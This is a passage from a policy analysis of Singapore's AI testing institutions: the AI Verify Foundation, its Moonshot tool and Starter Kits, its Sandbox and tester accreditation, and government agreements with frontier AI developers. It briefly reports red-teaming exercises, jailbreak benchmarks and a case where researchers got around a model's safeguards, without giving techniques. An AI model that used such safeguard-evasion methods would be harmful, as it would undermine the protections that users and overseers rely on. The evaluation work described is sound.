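IMDA consulted big technology firms, banks and smaller companies on the first version of AI Verify. One of the smaller companies was X0PA, which sells AI software for recruitment. Fairness tests matter a great deal to a recruitment product, so X0PA knew the subject well and had a commercial interest in the tests' design.

Moonshot drew on technology suppliers too. Ong Chen Hui, who chairs the Governing Committee, said the project would not have been possible without partners such as DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI. H2O.ai, another AI company and a Foundation member, described its own contribution in *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*. Companies don't seem to need to be members to work with IMDA on AI. Anthropic, which seems not to be a member, appears in IMDA's undated *List of Participants in Sandbox*, which does not name the sandbox.

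Outside organisations also have a less visible influence, through the test questions they write. An early version of Moonshot included benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and Google's BIG-bench, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2024). The January 2026 Starter Kit recommends ten "core benchmarks", six of which were still in development at the time. IMDA was developing five, all about Singapore or South-East Asia, and the industry consortium MLCommons was developing the sixth. The four that already existed came from MLCommons, the security company Lakera, Meta and Microsoft. For undesirable content, IMDA pairs the MLCommons questions with a judge model from Meta's Llama Guard family, because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives IMDA considered.

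Meta and Microsoft each wrote a test that customers may run on products built with the two companies' own models. An innocent explanation is that these companies employ many of the people who know how to attack a language model. Both tests are about security, and a supplier has good reason to want security weaknesses found. But a company tends to write tests for problems it has already thought of, and IMDA's own regional benchmarks were meant to cover what Western developers overlook.

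Some of that regional work involved people from outside the industry. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise with partner institutes from nine Asian countries. Experts in culture and language described stereotypes in their own countries, then looked for them in language models' answers. They found biased output, most often about gender, both in everyday use and when testers deliberately tried to provoke it. IMDA says the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks.

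The Starter Kit for language-model applications also went through a public consultation. Companies in the Foundation's 2025 testing pilot had asked for industry standards on what to test and how, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), and IMDA offered the draft kit as a first response. Anyone could email comments in the four weeks to 25 June 2025, as EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported. More than 60 companies gave feedback.

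The clearest change is the addition of a fifth risk, biased decisions, in the final version. The draft covered four, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its 'starter kit' for generative AI apps*. An industry that had captured the process would be unlikely to ask for another risk, but IMDA doesn't seem to have published the consultation responses, so it is unclear whether anyone did ask. The final version cites Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act of 2025, which may have influenced the change as much as the consultation did.

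The acknowledgements give a rough idea of who took part, but IMDA puts everyone who commented, joined a testing programme or supplied a case study into one list. It includes IBM, Meta, Mistral, Resaro and Salesforce, but not Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Dell or Red Hat, which all have votes on the Governing Committee (Amazon through AWS). Most of the names are smaller software companies, banks, consultancies and testing firms. Three of the testing firms, AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan, later won accreditation from the Foundation, which measures testers' skills against the Starter Kit, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. The list also has two dozen individuals and ten public bodies, but no recognisable consumer group or trade union.

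The biggest companies were more involved in the kit for agents. Chee reported that IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore AISI and more than 20 firms that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. IMDA had released a draft of the earlier kit for public comment, but there is no sign that it did so for this one. It plans to update the guide in response to feedback, but the first version will already have shaped the discussion by then.

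IMDA issued both Starter Kits under its own name, so the Governing Committee's rules do not clearly give its members a vote on them. IMDA asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their views on the guidance on agents, so they could influence it without a vote. Anyone looking for regulatory capture would probably learn more from a list of who proposed which changes to these two documents than from the committee's voting record.

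### What the code repositories show

The software is easier to trace than the guidance because it is on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. On 3 February 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* had 308 stars, which work roughly like bookmarks, and 59 forks, which are copies that other people can change. Its code had been updated that day. The foundation's companion *moonshot-data*, which stores questions and scoring methods, has had 722 commits, or saved sets of changes.

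These figures show that people were maintaining Moonshot, but not how much of the work came from outside IMDA. Commits are listed by username, which may not reveal an employer, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by organisation. *moonshot-cicd*, a newer IMDA version that developers can build into their automatic software checks, lists IMDA as the developer. Moonshot had only two open issues (unresolved bug reports or requests) in February, which could reflect diligent maintenance or a small number of outside users. On this evidence, Moonshot looks more like a government product with some corporate help than a project run by a large community.

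### What an outsider can check

Any programmer can read Moonshot's code and the questions stored with it, and see how it calculates a score. If the Foundation removed a difficult set of questions, the repository's history would show the change.

Some of the tests are less open than the software that runs them. Lakera provides its benchmark only on request. When the Starter Kit came out, MLCommons had published results from an early version of its test for jailbreaks (attacks that get around a model's safety rules) but had not released the test. Outsiders can read the instructions Moonshot gives GPT-4o for judging answers, but OpenAI controls the model and can change or retire it, after which the same answers might get different marks.

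Companies can run Moonshot on their own computers and decide whether to share the report. The public can't tell from the open-source repository which products companies have tested, how those products scored or how many companies repeated a test until they got an A.

The code also doesn't show why a risk is missing. The Foundation's 2023 catalogue of language-model tests has a separate category for extreme risks. The Starter Kit doesn't, and mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only as examples of undesirable content. This makes sense for guidance aimed at shops and hospitals, since those dangers come mainly from the underlying model. But the Foundation proposed its minimum set of safety tests for model developers in the catalogue, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still describes that catalogue as a draft open for comment. The Foundation has finished guidance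 for companies that use AI models much more quickly than guidance for those that build them.

### Nobody seems to have tested the tests

No independent evaluation of the Toolkit, Moonshot or either Starter Kit appears to exist. The OECD's *Project Moonshot* is a catalogue entry that describes the software without assessing how well it works. Sweadha D calls the guidance particularly valuable in *Lessons from IMDA’s LLM Testing Starter Kit*, but that is one practitioner's opinion on a company blog.

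This will matter more if other countries adopt Singapore's methods, because a weakness in the original tests could then spread well beyond the Foundation's members. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the Toolkit and the Starter Kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

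Moonshot is free, so evaluating it need not be expensive. A university could build a chatbot with 50 known faults, run Moonshot on it and count how many of the faults turn up in the results. It could also have people mark a few hundred of the chatbot's replies and compare their marks with the automated judge's.

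## The sandbox and the accreditation of commercial testers

A company that runs Moonshot on its own chatbot is assessing its own product. The AI Verify Foundation has two programmes that bring in commercial testing firms instead. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces these firms to companies with AI applications to test, and the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) accredits firms that the Foundation considers competent. Resaro, one of the first five accredited firms, also has a vote on the Foundation's Governing Committee.

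### What the pilot found

The Sandbox grew out of the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot. Assurance means checking a product and giving others evidence that it works as promised. The pilot was meant to shape standards for assurance and expand the market for it in Singapore and abroad, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

The AI Verify Foundation said the 17 deployers and 16 testing firms came from Singapore and eight other places. TechNode Global reported that the deployers worked in ten industries, including finance and healthcare. Applications had to be in use or headed for use, so prototypes did not qualify. The foundation also required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application.

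The main finding was that testing still needs people. According to The Straits Times, IMDA and the Foundation said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, then the Foundation's executive director, said the technology was not good enough "to blindly trust".

Several testing firms quoted on the AI Verify Foundation's Sandbox page came to similar conclusions. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS thought running tests and computing numbers was easy, but choosing the tests and interpreting the numbers was hard. PwC found that businesses wanted technical accuracy but also had internal, often subjective standards for things like tone and suitability for customers.

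The finding is plausible, even though these firms sell expertise and benefit if people think testing requires experts. A program can check whether a chatbot's answer matches a refund policy, but a person has to know which mistakes would do the most damage in a particular hospital or bank. If so, the value of a test depends heavily on who carries it out, and a company buying its first one has little idea whom to hire. One of the pilot's objectives was already to lay a foundation for future accreditation programmes.

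### How the Sandbox works

The pilot became a permanent programme on 7 July 2025. Deployers and testers volunteer for the Foundation's Sandbox, and the Foundation introduces them to each other. The deployer chooses a tester after commercial discussions, and the two have three months to finish the testing and write a case study for publication. The Sandbox relaxes no rules, unlike sandboxes in finance, which usually let a company try out a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches.

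According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an overview of the rules, IMDA and the Foundation never run the tests themselves. The testing takes place on the deployer's or the tester's own systems. The tester doesn't have to follow the Starter Kit or use Moonshot, but if it doesn't, IMDA and the Foundation want to know why. This feedback lets them find out which parts of their guidance don't work in practice and gives commercial testers an early say in revisions.

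By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total almost certainly includes the pilot, because the recap lists 13 case studies from the latest cohort, the pilot had 17, and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts from February 2025, when the pilot began. The Sandbox itself therefore seems to have supported 13 tests in a little over ten months.

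The 13 applications include a legal research tool, an accounting app with AI agents, a voicebot that trains medical students to show empathy, and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. They are not a representative sample of AI in use, because companies with weak products can stay away and the Sandbox accepts only applications that would add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know. An ordinary customer-service chatbot might not be accepted if similar ones had already been tested, even though it could affect more people than an experimental agent would.

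### Testing a hospital's chatbot

Changi General Hospital, part of the public healthcare group SingHealth, worked with the testing firm Guardrails AI on a chatbot for junior doctors. The doctors use it to look up SingHealth's guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses.

The most obvious risk is that the chatbot gives a wrong dose. It could make one up, or find the right guideline but miss an exception for patients with kidney disease. A tester following IMDA's Starter Kit would compare the chatbot's answers with the guidelines and have clinicians check a sample of the scores.

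Guardrails AI concluded from the programme that companies have to define good behaviour as carefully as bad behaviour. It is easy to agree that a medical chatbot should never invent a dose, but harder to decide how many warnings a good answer should include when a doctor wants one number quickly. Doctors could learn to skip the warnings if there are too many, but including too few could hurt a patient.

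The Foundation's recap doesn't give a score for this chatbot or any of the other 12 applications, and the Sandbox's rules don't require one. A case study should describe the application, the risks, the tests, the metrics and the thresholds that separate good results from bad ones, as well as practical difficulties and each side's effort. But the rules call for participants to publish only "limited details (not actual test results)", so a patient could learn the threshold for passing without learning whether the chatbot met it.

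Participants can choose to reveal more. The Foundation published results from a pilot test that AIQURIS and AIDX worked on, according to AIQURIS's *Stronger AI assurance through expert testing partners*. But deployers that can choose which scores to publish will probably publish the good ones.

The rules also set no consequence for a bad result. If a tester found that a medical chatbot often gave wrong doses, the Sandbox would not require the hospital to fix it or switch it off. The hospital would still have strong reasons to do so, including its duty to patients and the risk of a lawsuit. A company whose chatbot gives poor financial tips might be slower to act.

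### Who sees the results and who pays

Test results are confidential to the deployer and the tester. IMDA, the Foundation and other regulators don't see them unless the deployer or the tester asks to share them and the relevant body agrees. As worded, the rule lets a tester make this request on its own and doesn't specify whether the deployer has to consent. A tester that wanted more work would be unlikely to make the request without the deployer's consent.

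Other Singapore regulators can take part in the Sandbox, at least as observers, alongside IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission. They might use what they learn to write their own testing requirements, but participants can choose not to involve them. Regulators that take part aren't expected to provide "regulatory certainty", so a bank whose chatbot did well would get no promise that the financial regulator would accept it.

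There is a good case for this privacy, because companies will probably let testers look harder for faults if the findings don't go straight to a regulator. Fixing a fault improves the product even if the company never discloses it. The Sandbox might also attract few volunteers without privacy. But regulators are likely to learn least about the applications that most need their attention. IMDA also writes guidance based partly on the Sandbox, and may have to rely on case studies that leave out how the products performed.

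IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions. The deployer pays whatever fee it agrees with the tester. The overview warns deployers that testers who worked for free in earlier rounds may now expect to be paid. A free test can help a young testing firm win a customer and appear in a government-backed case study.

IMDA and the Foundation also planned to pay deployers part of the testing fee, and testing in Singapore would count in a deployer's favour. The Foundation published the plan in July 2025, and its FAQ still described the two bodies as "working towards" it after AI TAP launched in October 2026. Either the funding is still not in place or the FAQ is out of date.

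A tester paid by the company it is testing has a reason to be lenient, especially if it wants repeat business. Financial auditors have the same problem, which regulators address partly through independence rules and public inspections of audit work. The Sandbox's published rules include nothing similar. The pilot required the tester to be a separate organisation, but such a tester can still need the client's money. A public grant to the deployer would lower the cost of testing, but the tester would still have a reason to please the deployer.

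### How a tester becomes accredited

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced AI TAP on 18 May 2026. She said companies that want proper testing naturally ask whom they can trust to do it (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). The Foundation explained that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and that specialists were in short supply (EDB, 2026).

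The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five things that the Foundation assesses:

- **Technical ability.** The Foundation checks the specific testing services that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit for language-model applications.
- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
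- **Finances.** It has to be financially sustainable.
- **Operations.** It needs enough staff and capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope.** What it says it does has to match what it can actually do.

The technical check is the most useful to a buyer, who usually can't tell a rigorous test from a superficial one. The financial check may also help with independence, because a firm close to bankruptcy would find it harder to upset a large client. The commitment to Singapore is more about industrial policy. It could keep out a good foreign tester that works remotely, though a local presence makes a firm easier to hold to account.

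The five published criteria do not include independence from clients. At a Foundation event in May 2026, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove "there is independence" as well as competence. But a firm could meet all five criteria while earning most of its income from a single company whose products it tests.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal. A short term makes sense because the field changes quickly. The Foundation charges no fees, so the programme stays open to small firms and the Foundation loses no income when it rejects an applicant.

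The Foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that the company that hires the tester remains responsible for the risks it accepts. The scope excludes ongoing monitoring, changes made after an assessment, checks on a company's internal governance, and risks from connecting an application to other companies' systems. Some of these exclusions matter a great deal for AI agents, which often work across several companies' software. IMDA's own Starter Kit for agents recommends continuous monitoring and retesting.

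### The first five firms

The Foundation accredited AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said accreditation recognises specific skills and does not mean that a firm can test every kind of AI system. A buyer therefore needs to know what each firm's accreditation covers, but neither AsiaOne nor Chee, who reported the same announcement, gave those details.

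The five winners were unsurprising, since all had shown interest by May and four had done most of the Sandbox's recent work. Those four did nine of the 13 tests in the latest cohort, with AIDX and Knovel doing three each, Vulcan two and Resaro one. PwC, the fifth winner, did none, but its comments on the Sandbox page suggest that it took part earlier.

This is a sensible way to find competent testers, since the Foundation had already seen how these firms work. It also gives firms that joined early an advantage over equally good newcomers, who might have no case study to prove their competence. The early firms could build a track record with the Foundation's help, use it to apply for accreditation, and then receive the customer introductions that the Foundation offers accredited firms.

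The Foundation also asked industry to help define what accreditation should cover, and on its *News* page it thanks unnamed "industry partners" for feedback that shaped the programme. Testing firms know better than most officials what good testing involves, so it made sense to consult them. But established firms also gain from requirements that they already meet and that new competitors would struggle with.

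Asenion, Advai and Ernst & Young had also expressed interest but were not among the first five. They may not have applied, or may still be waiting. Asenion and Advai appear on the AI Verify Foundation's page of general members' statements, so membership evidently did not guarantee an interested firm a place in the first group. There doesn't seem to be a public count of applications or refusals, so it is hard to judge how demanding the programme is.

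### Resaro's two roles

Resaro is the only accredited firm that is also a premier member, and so the only one with a vote. AIDX may be a general member, because the general members' page has an unsigned statement that matches its business and appears where AIDX would fall alphabetically. Any of the other accredited firms could also be general members.

Resaro favoured accreditation before the programme existed. According to the Sandbox page, the firm thought formal accreditation of testers and their methods could help make testing consistent. At the Foundation's event in May 2026, its co-chief executive, April Chin, argued that accreditation would also help establish a common definition of a trustworthy product. Five months later the Foundation accredited Resaro. The programme's structure created a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone acted on it, because a firm with a vote in the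 Foundation applied to it for a commercially valuable endorsement.

No public evidence suggests that the Foundation favoured Resaro. The firm had tested applications in the Sandbox and contributed algorithms to the AI Verify Toolkit, so it had a reasonable claim to accreditation on merit. It also did fewer of the latest 13 tests than AIDX, Knovel or Vulcan, which would be unlikely if the Foundation were steering work towards it. Four firms without a vote on the committee won accreditation on the same day.

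It isn't clear who made the decisions. The Foundation refers to an "independent accreditation process" without naming an assessor or a panel, or explaining what the process is independent of. The charter does not list accreditation among the Governing Committee's responsibilities, so Resaro's representative may have had no part in it. But neither the charter nor AI TAP's public documents include a recusal rule.

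The recruiter GrabJobs' advertisement *AI Testing Accreditation Manager* describes a part-time job on a one-year contract, at S$9,000 or slightly more a month, for someone to review applications from AI testing firms and recommend which to accredit. The duties closely resemble AI TAP's, including the annual renewals, but the advertisement doesn't name the employer. If the job is at the Foundation, one part-time manager may do much of the assessment, and somebody else presumably approves the recommendations.

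Resaro's position could matter even if it does not vote on its own application. At the Governing Committee's confidential meetings, the firm may hear about testing plans before its competitors do. Staff who assess the firm could also find it awkward to reject a company whose representative they regularly meet. A rival seeking accreditation has to show the Foundation how it tests AI, and it may worry because it has no published assurance that a competitor on the committee won't see the material.

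Neither Resaro nor the Foundation seems to have addressed the conflict publicly. When Resaro announced a partnership with Temus, a technology firm backed by Temasek, Chin called Resaro "a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation and an independent AI assurance provider", as TechNode Global reported. She evidently saw no contradiction between the two roles. Resaro may well be independent of the companies whose products it tests, but that does not make it independent of the body that accredits it.

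### What the international standard would require

Accreditation bodies in other fields have dealt with this kind of conflict for decades. The usual rules are in ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for organisations that accredit laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. It requires an accreditation body to identify ties that could threaten its impartiality, deal with them and record how it did so, but it doesn't forbid all ties with the firms the body assesses.

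AI TAP's public documents don't mention the standard, and the Foundation has not claimed to follow it. The comparison below uses only public information, and any internal rules the Foundation has could change some of the answers.

| What ISO/IEC 17011 requires | What is public about AI TAP |
|---|---|
| People who could influence a decision disclose conflicts of interest | No disclosure or recusal rule |
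| The people who decide are different from those who assessed the applicant | No named assessors or decision-makers |
| The body manages risks arising from its governance and relationships | Nothing on Resaro's vote |
| No single interest dominates the groups that help safeguard impartiality | Thanks to unnamed industry partners, with no mention of other groups |
| Applicants can appeal | No appeals procedure |
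| The body does not sell or provide the kind of testing it accredits | The Foundation leaves Sandbox tests to commercial testers |

The last row reflects well on the Foundation, which gives away software and advice but doesn't compete with the firms it accredits. The other gaps look easy to close. The Foundation could name the people who make the decisions, bar premier members' representatives from the process and let a rejected firm appeal to someone outside the Foundation. Resaro could keep both its seat and its accreditation under these changes.

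Singapore already has a specialist accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, which began an AI programme in February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). That programme covers how an organisation manages its AI, whereas AI TAP covers technical tests of AI applications. The council could perhaps run both. But accreditation normally depends on a settled standard for the work itself, and Singapore's proposed international standard for testing generative AI is not finished. The Foundation knows the subject better than a general accreditation body would, and could start sooner.

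Membership bodies sometimes accredit their own members. CREST, which represents cybersecurity companies, has opened an accreditation for services that use AI, and more than 50 of its members have started the process. Buyers can see that CREST is an industry body and judge its approval accordingly. But the Foundation belongs to a government agency, so a buyer could easily mistake its accreditation for the state's judgement and never learn that one of the accredited firms has a vote in the Foundation.

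The Foundation also has a broader conflict of interest, which would remain even if Resaro left. The Sandbox aims partly to support the growth of a viable market for AI assurance, and AI TAP is meant to build a pipeline of competent testing firms. The Foundation therefore has a reason to want more accredited testers as well as a duty to reject weak ones. Strict standards could still help the market by making accreditation worth having. But with only five firms on the list, rejecting one would set back the effort to build that market, and the temptation to be lenient may be strongest when the first accreditations come up for renewal in October 2027.

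## Singapore's separate agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

The AI Verify Foundation's Sandbox and accreditation programme deal with applications and do not let Singapore examine the underlying models. To do so, the government has to approach developers. Between May and October 2026, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft already had votes on the Foundation's Governing Committee. Only the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements have much to do with testing, and none of the four seems to give Singapore access to models before release.

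### The institute that tests models

On 22 May 2024 IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre's S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation and IMDA began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also covers work on data sharing and the training of 100 researchers. So the institute's share is probably much smaller, and there doesn't seem to be a public figure for it.

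IMDA sets baseline policy for the Singapore AI Safety Institute and represents it abroad. It also owns the Foundation, so the two bodies answer to the same agency. They also share software called Moonshot, which the institute has used in tests with other countries. The institute lists no corporate members, but companies that helped build Moonshot have had a small, indirect influence on how the institute tests.

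Much of its work concerns languages other than English. Singapore AISI led one joint exercise in which participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK helped test two language models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and people assessed the replies. The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some types of harm than others, and the automated assessments did not always match the human ones.

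Both models were open-weight, so the institutes could download and run them without a developer's permission. They couldn't do the same with the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which run on servers that the companies control. Singapore AISI has also worked with South Korea's institute on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's on whether automated judges are consistent across languages. Singapore AISI's account of its work doesn't include a test of an unreleased commercial model.

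### OpenAI and Google bring engineers and research

On 20 May 2026, MDDI announced agreements with OpenAI and Google, both mainly about using AI. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million, according to MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). That is six times the grant that funds the Digital Trust Centre. EDB, Singapore's investment promotion agency, said the commitment had no timeframe.

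The centrepiece is an Applied AI Lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States. OpenAI plans to expand it to more than 200 technical roles over the next few years. Many will be forward-deployed engineers, who help customers in fields such as public services, finance and healthcare build AI into their operations. The company will also train teachers, software engineers and small businesses. MDDI's announcement contains nothing about testing OpenAI's models or getting access to them before release.

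Google's agreement follows one it signed in 2022 with the government's Smart Nation and Digital Government Group. The new agreement focuses on applying Google DeepMind's work to research in health, life sciences and education, according to w.media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026), which gives no investment figure. The agreement's closest reference to testing is its stated aim of a "secure and trusted ecosystem". Google has a commercial partnership with the ministry that is considering how Singapore's governance frameworks may need to change so that organisations can use AI agents. IMDA also consulted Google, among other companies, on its Starter Kit for testing agents.

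A government can properly ask a company to bring jobs and research, but MDDI is also responsible for AI policy, and the two agreements give it more to lose if it falls out with either company. A minister who had just announced a company's S$300 million commitment might hesitate to publish a test result that embarrassed that company.

### Microsoft and the question of access

The Microsoft agreement came out of a cybersecurity scare. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. It gave the model only to a group of firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency urged local firms to fix their own systems, but governments outside the programme couldn't examine the model themselves.

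IMDA and Microsoft signed their memorandum on 12 June. According to TechNode Global, they agreed to research AI safety and security, share information, and develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models. The research includes agents and multilingual safety, and they plan to build evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks together. The coverage doesn't include an investment figure.

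The most unusual part is the work on access to frontier models. IMDA, Singapore AISI and Microsoft will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access for purposes such as security testing. They will write a white paper on those users' needs and on policy expectations for the companies that provide the models. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet. If it does appear, it could help Singapore ask other developers for specific terms, such as how many weeks testers need with a model and who may see the findings.

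Microsoft was a slightly odd choice of partner. IMDA acknowledged that it isn't a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models*. IMDA chose to work with it because Microsoft has its own large language model and its cloud service offers models from many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud service helps with testing models that are already on sale, but Microsoft presumably couldn't give IMDA an unreleased OpenAI model without OpenAI's consent.

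Microsoft also has a commercial interest in what the white paper says, because it sells access to models and the paper will discuss what governments should expect from the sellers. Informational capture could start here, with officials learning what is feasible from a company that would have to pay for it. Microsoft knows a great deal about the practical problems, though, and has signed similar agreements with the UK and the US. If the white paper is published, a university or a rival company could at least point out what it left out.

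### Anthropic promises exchanges without early access

Anthropic's agreement is the only one of the four in which a leading frontier developer has publicly agreed to work on testing. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and MDDI's permanent secretary, Chng Kai Fong, signed the memorandum on 14 October 2026, when the company opened its Singapore office. Under the memorandum, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*, the company will hold technical exchanges on model testing standards and incident response with the Singapore bodies that work on AI safety, security and assurance. The assurance bodies could include the Foundation, though neither side seems to have named it.

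At the opening, Mann said that nobody really knows what a new model can do when the company trains it, and that working with safety institutes helps to find out. This is a good argument for giving the institutes access to models before release. The agreement covers testing and evaluation, but Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, confirmed to reporters that it gives Singapore no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety pact*).

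Testing a model after release is still useful. Anthropic has worked with Singapore institutions since 2023, including on a red-teaming project in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Local testers may well notice failures in Malay or Tamil that an American team would miss, and the company can correct them in a later version. But a tester who first sees a model on launch day can't persuade anyone to delay the launch. Nobody has announced what Anthropic must do if Singapore finds a serious fault, or whether the public would hear about it.

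The agreement also covers AI adoption by businesses and government. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government technology agency, already use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security* (Koh, 2026). *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave no investment figure or planned headcount. The 12 local vacancies on its website that day were in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, and the company had no immediate plans to do research in Singapore. Singapore's testers will therefore probably deal mostly with Anthropic staff in other countries.

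### The state's stake in Anthropic

The Singapore state has also invested in Anthropic through GIC, its sovereign wealth fund. GIC first invested in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round, and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026, Koh reported. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in October, at a valuation that could reach US$2 trillion. If Singapore AISI publicly reported a serious fault in a Claude model shortly before the sale, the state could lose money on its investment.

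Material capture usually starts with the company, but here the government already has a financial interest in the company's success, before any lobbying. That interest may not always favour silence, because a long-term investor would rather learn about a dangerous fault from a test than from a disaster. There is no sign that GIC had any part in the memorandum, which MDDI signed. But if Singapore published nothing critical about Claude, outsiders could not rule out the financial interest as one possible reason.

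### What Australia published

Neither the Singapore government nor the four companies seem to have published the texts of the agreements, so the public has to rely on press releases and what executives tell reporters. If Sellitto had not explained the position on priority access, people might reasonably have assumed that an agreement on "model evaluation" included it.

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and published the full text on a government website. Its short safety section calls for technical exchanges and collaboration with institutions including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of what AI can do and the risks it poses. The memorandum doesn't give the institute a right to test models before release, require Anthropic to report incidents, or require either side to publish results. It is a statement of intent without legal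 effect, so neither side could enforce it in court.

The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum also states that it confers no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and leaves the government free to work with other companies. A similar disclaimer would be valuable in Singapore. Singapore's agreement may have one, but without the text, neither a company competing with Anthropic for a GovTech contract nor a taxpayer who knows about GIC's investment can tell.

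Publishing the Australian memorandum doesn't seem to have damaged relations, and Anthropic signed with Singapore six months later. This weakens any argument that companies would refuse such agreements if the terms were public. However, the published memorandum may not cover everything, because it allows the two sides to make separate arrangements on particular subjects, and those could be private.

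The table sets out what is public about Singapore's four agreements.

| Company and date | Signed for Singapore by | Testing and model access | Investment or adoption | Place in the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 May | MDDI | Nothing announced | More than S$300 million and over 200 roles | General member |
| Google, 20 May | MDDI | No testing announced | AI for research, business and public services, with no sum reported | Premier member |
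| Microsoft, 12 June | IMDA | Joint evaluation tools and a white paper on access | None reported | Premier member |
| Anthropic, 14 October | MDDI | Technical exchanges, with no priority access before release | AI adoption by businesses and agencies, with no sum given | Apparently not a member |

OpenAI announced the largest investment of the four companies but no testing commitments, while Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to work on testing without announcing a sum. Among these agreements, larger announced investments seem to come with fewer testing commitments, so the size of a partnership is a poor guide to how closely Singapore scrutinizes a company. Four agreements are too few to show a pattern, though, and OpenAI may have made promises that aren't in the press release.

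### When Washington decides who gets access

Even a developer that wants to share a model may need its own government's permission. On 12 June 2026, the day of the Microsoft signing, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

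The controls came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Project Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

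The order is therefore no longer in force, but for 18 days it overrode any promise Anthropic might have made to a foreign tester. Anthropic also promised in the announcement to give the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Singapore didn't get an equivalent promise in October.

Singaporean member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI and how the government would secure it. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July, a week after the controls had ended. It said frontier models helped with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that capable models were already available for most purposes. It also said that access would continue to depend on export controls, geopolitics and commercial considerations, and that Singapore would work with multiple providers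 to become more resilient.

This is a sensible answer for most of the economy, since a bank can build a good customer-service chatbot on last year's model. It is less reassuring for a safety institute, because testers understand the dangers of advanced models least, and the two exceptions that MDDI mentioned are close to the institute's work. Having several providers also helps less because all four companies that signed memoranda are American. During the same period, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

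### Why premier members needed another agreement

Google and Microsoft had been premier members of the Foundation for almost three years when they signed their separate agreements. This suggests that membership was not Singapore's main channel for working with AI companies, since the two would otherwise have had little reason to sign.

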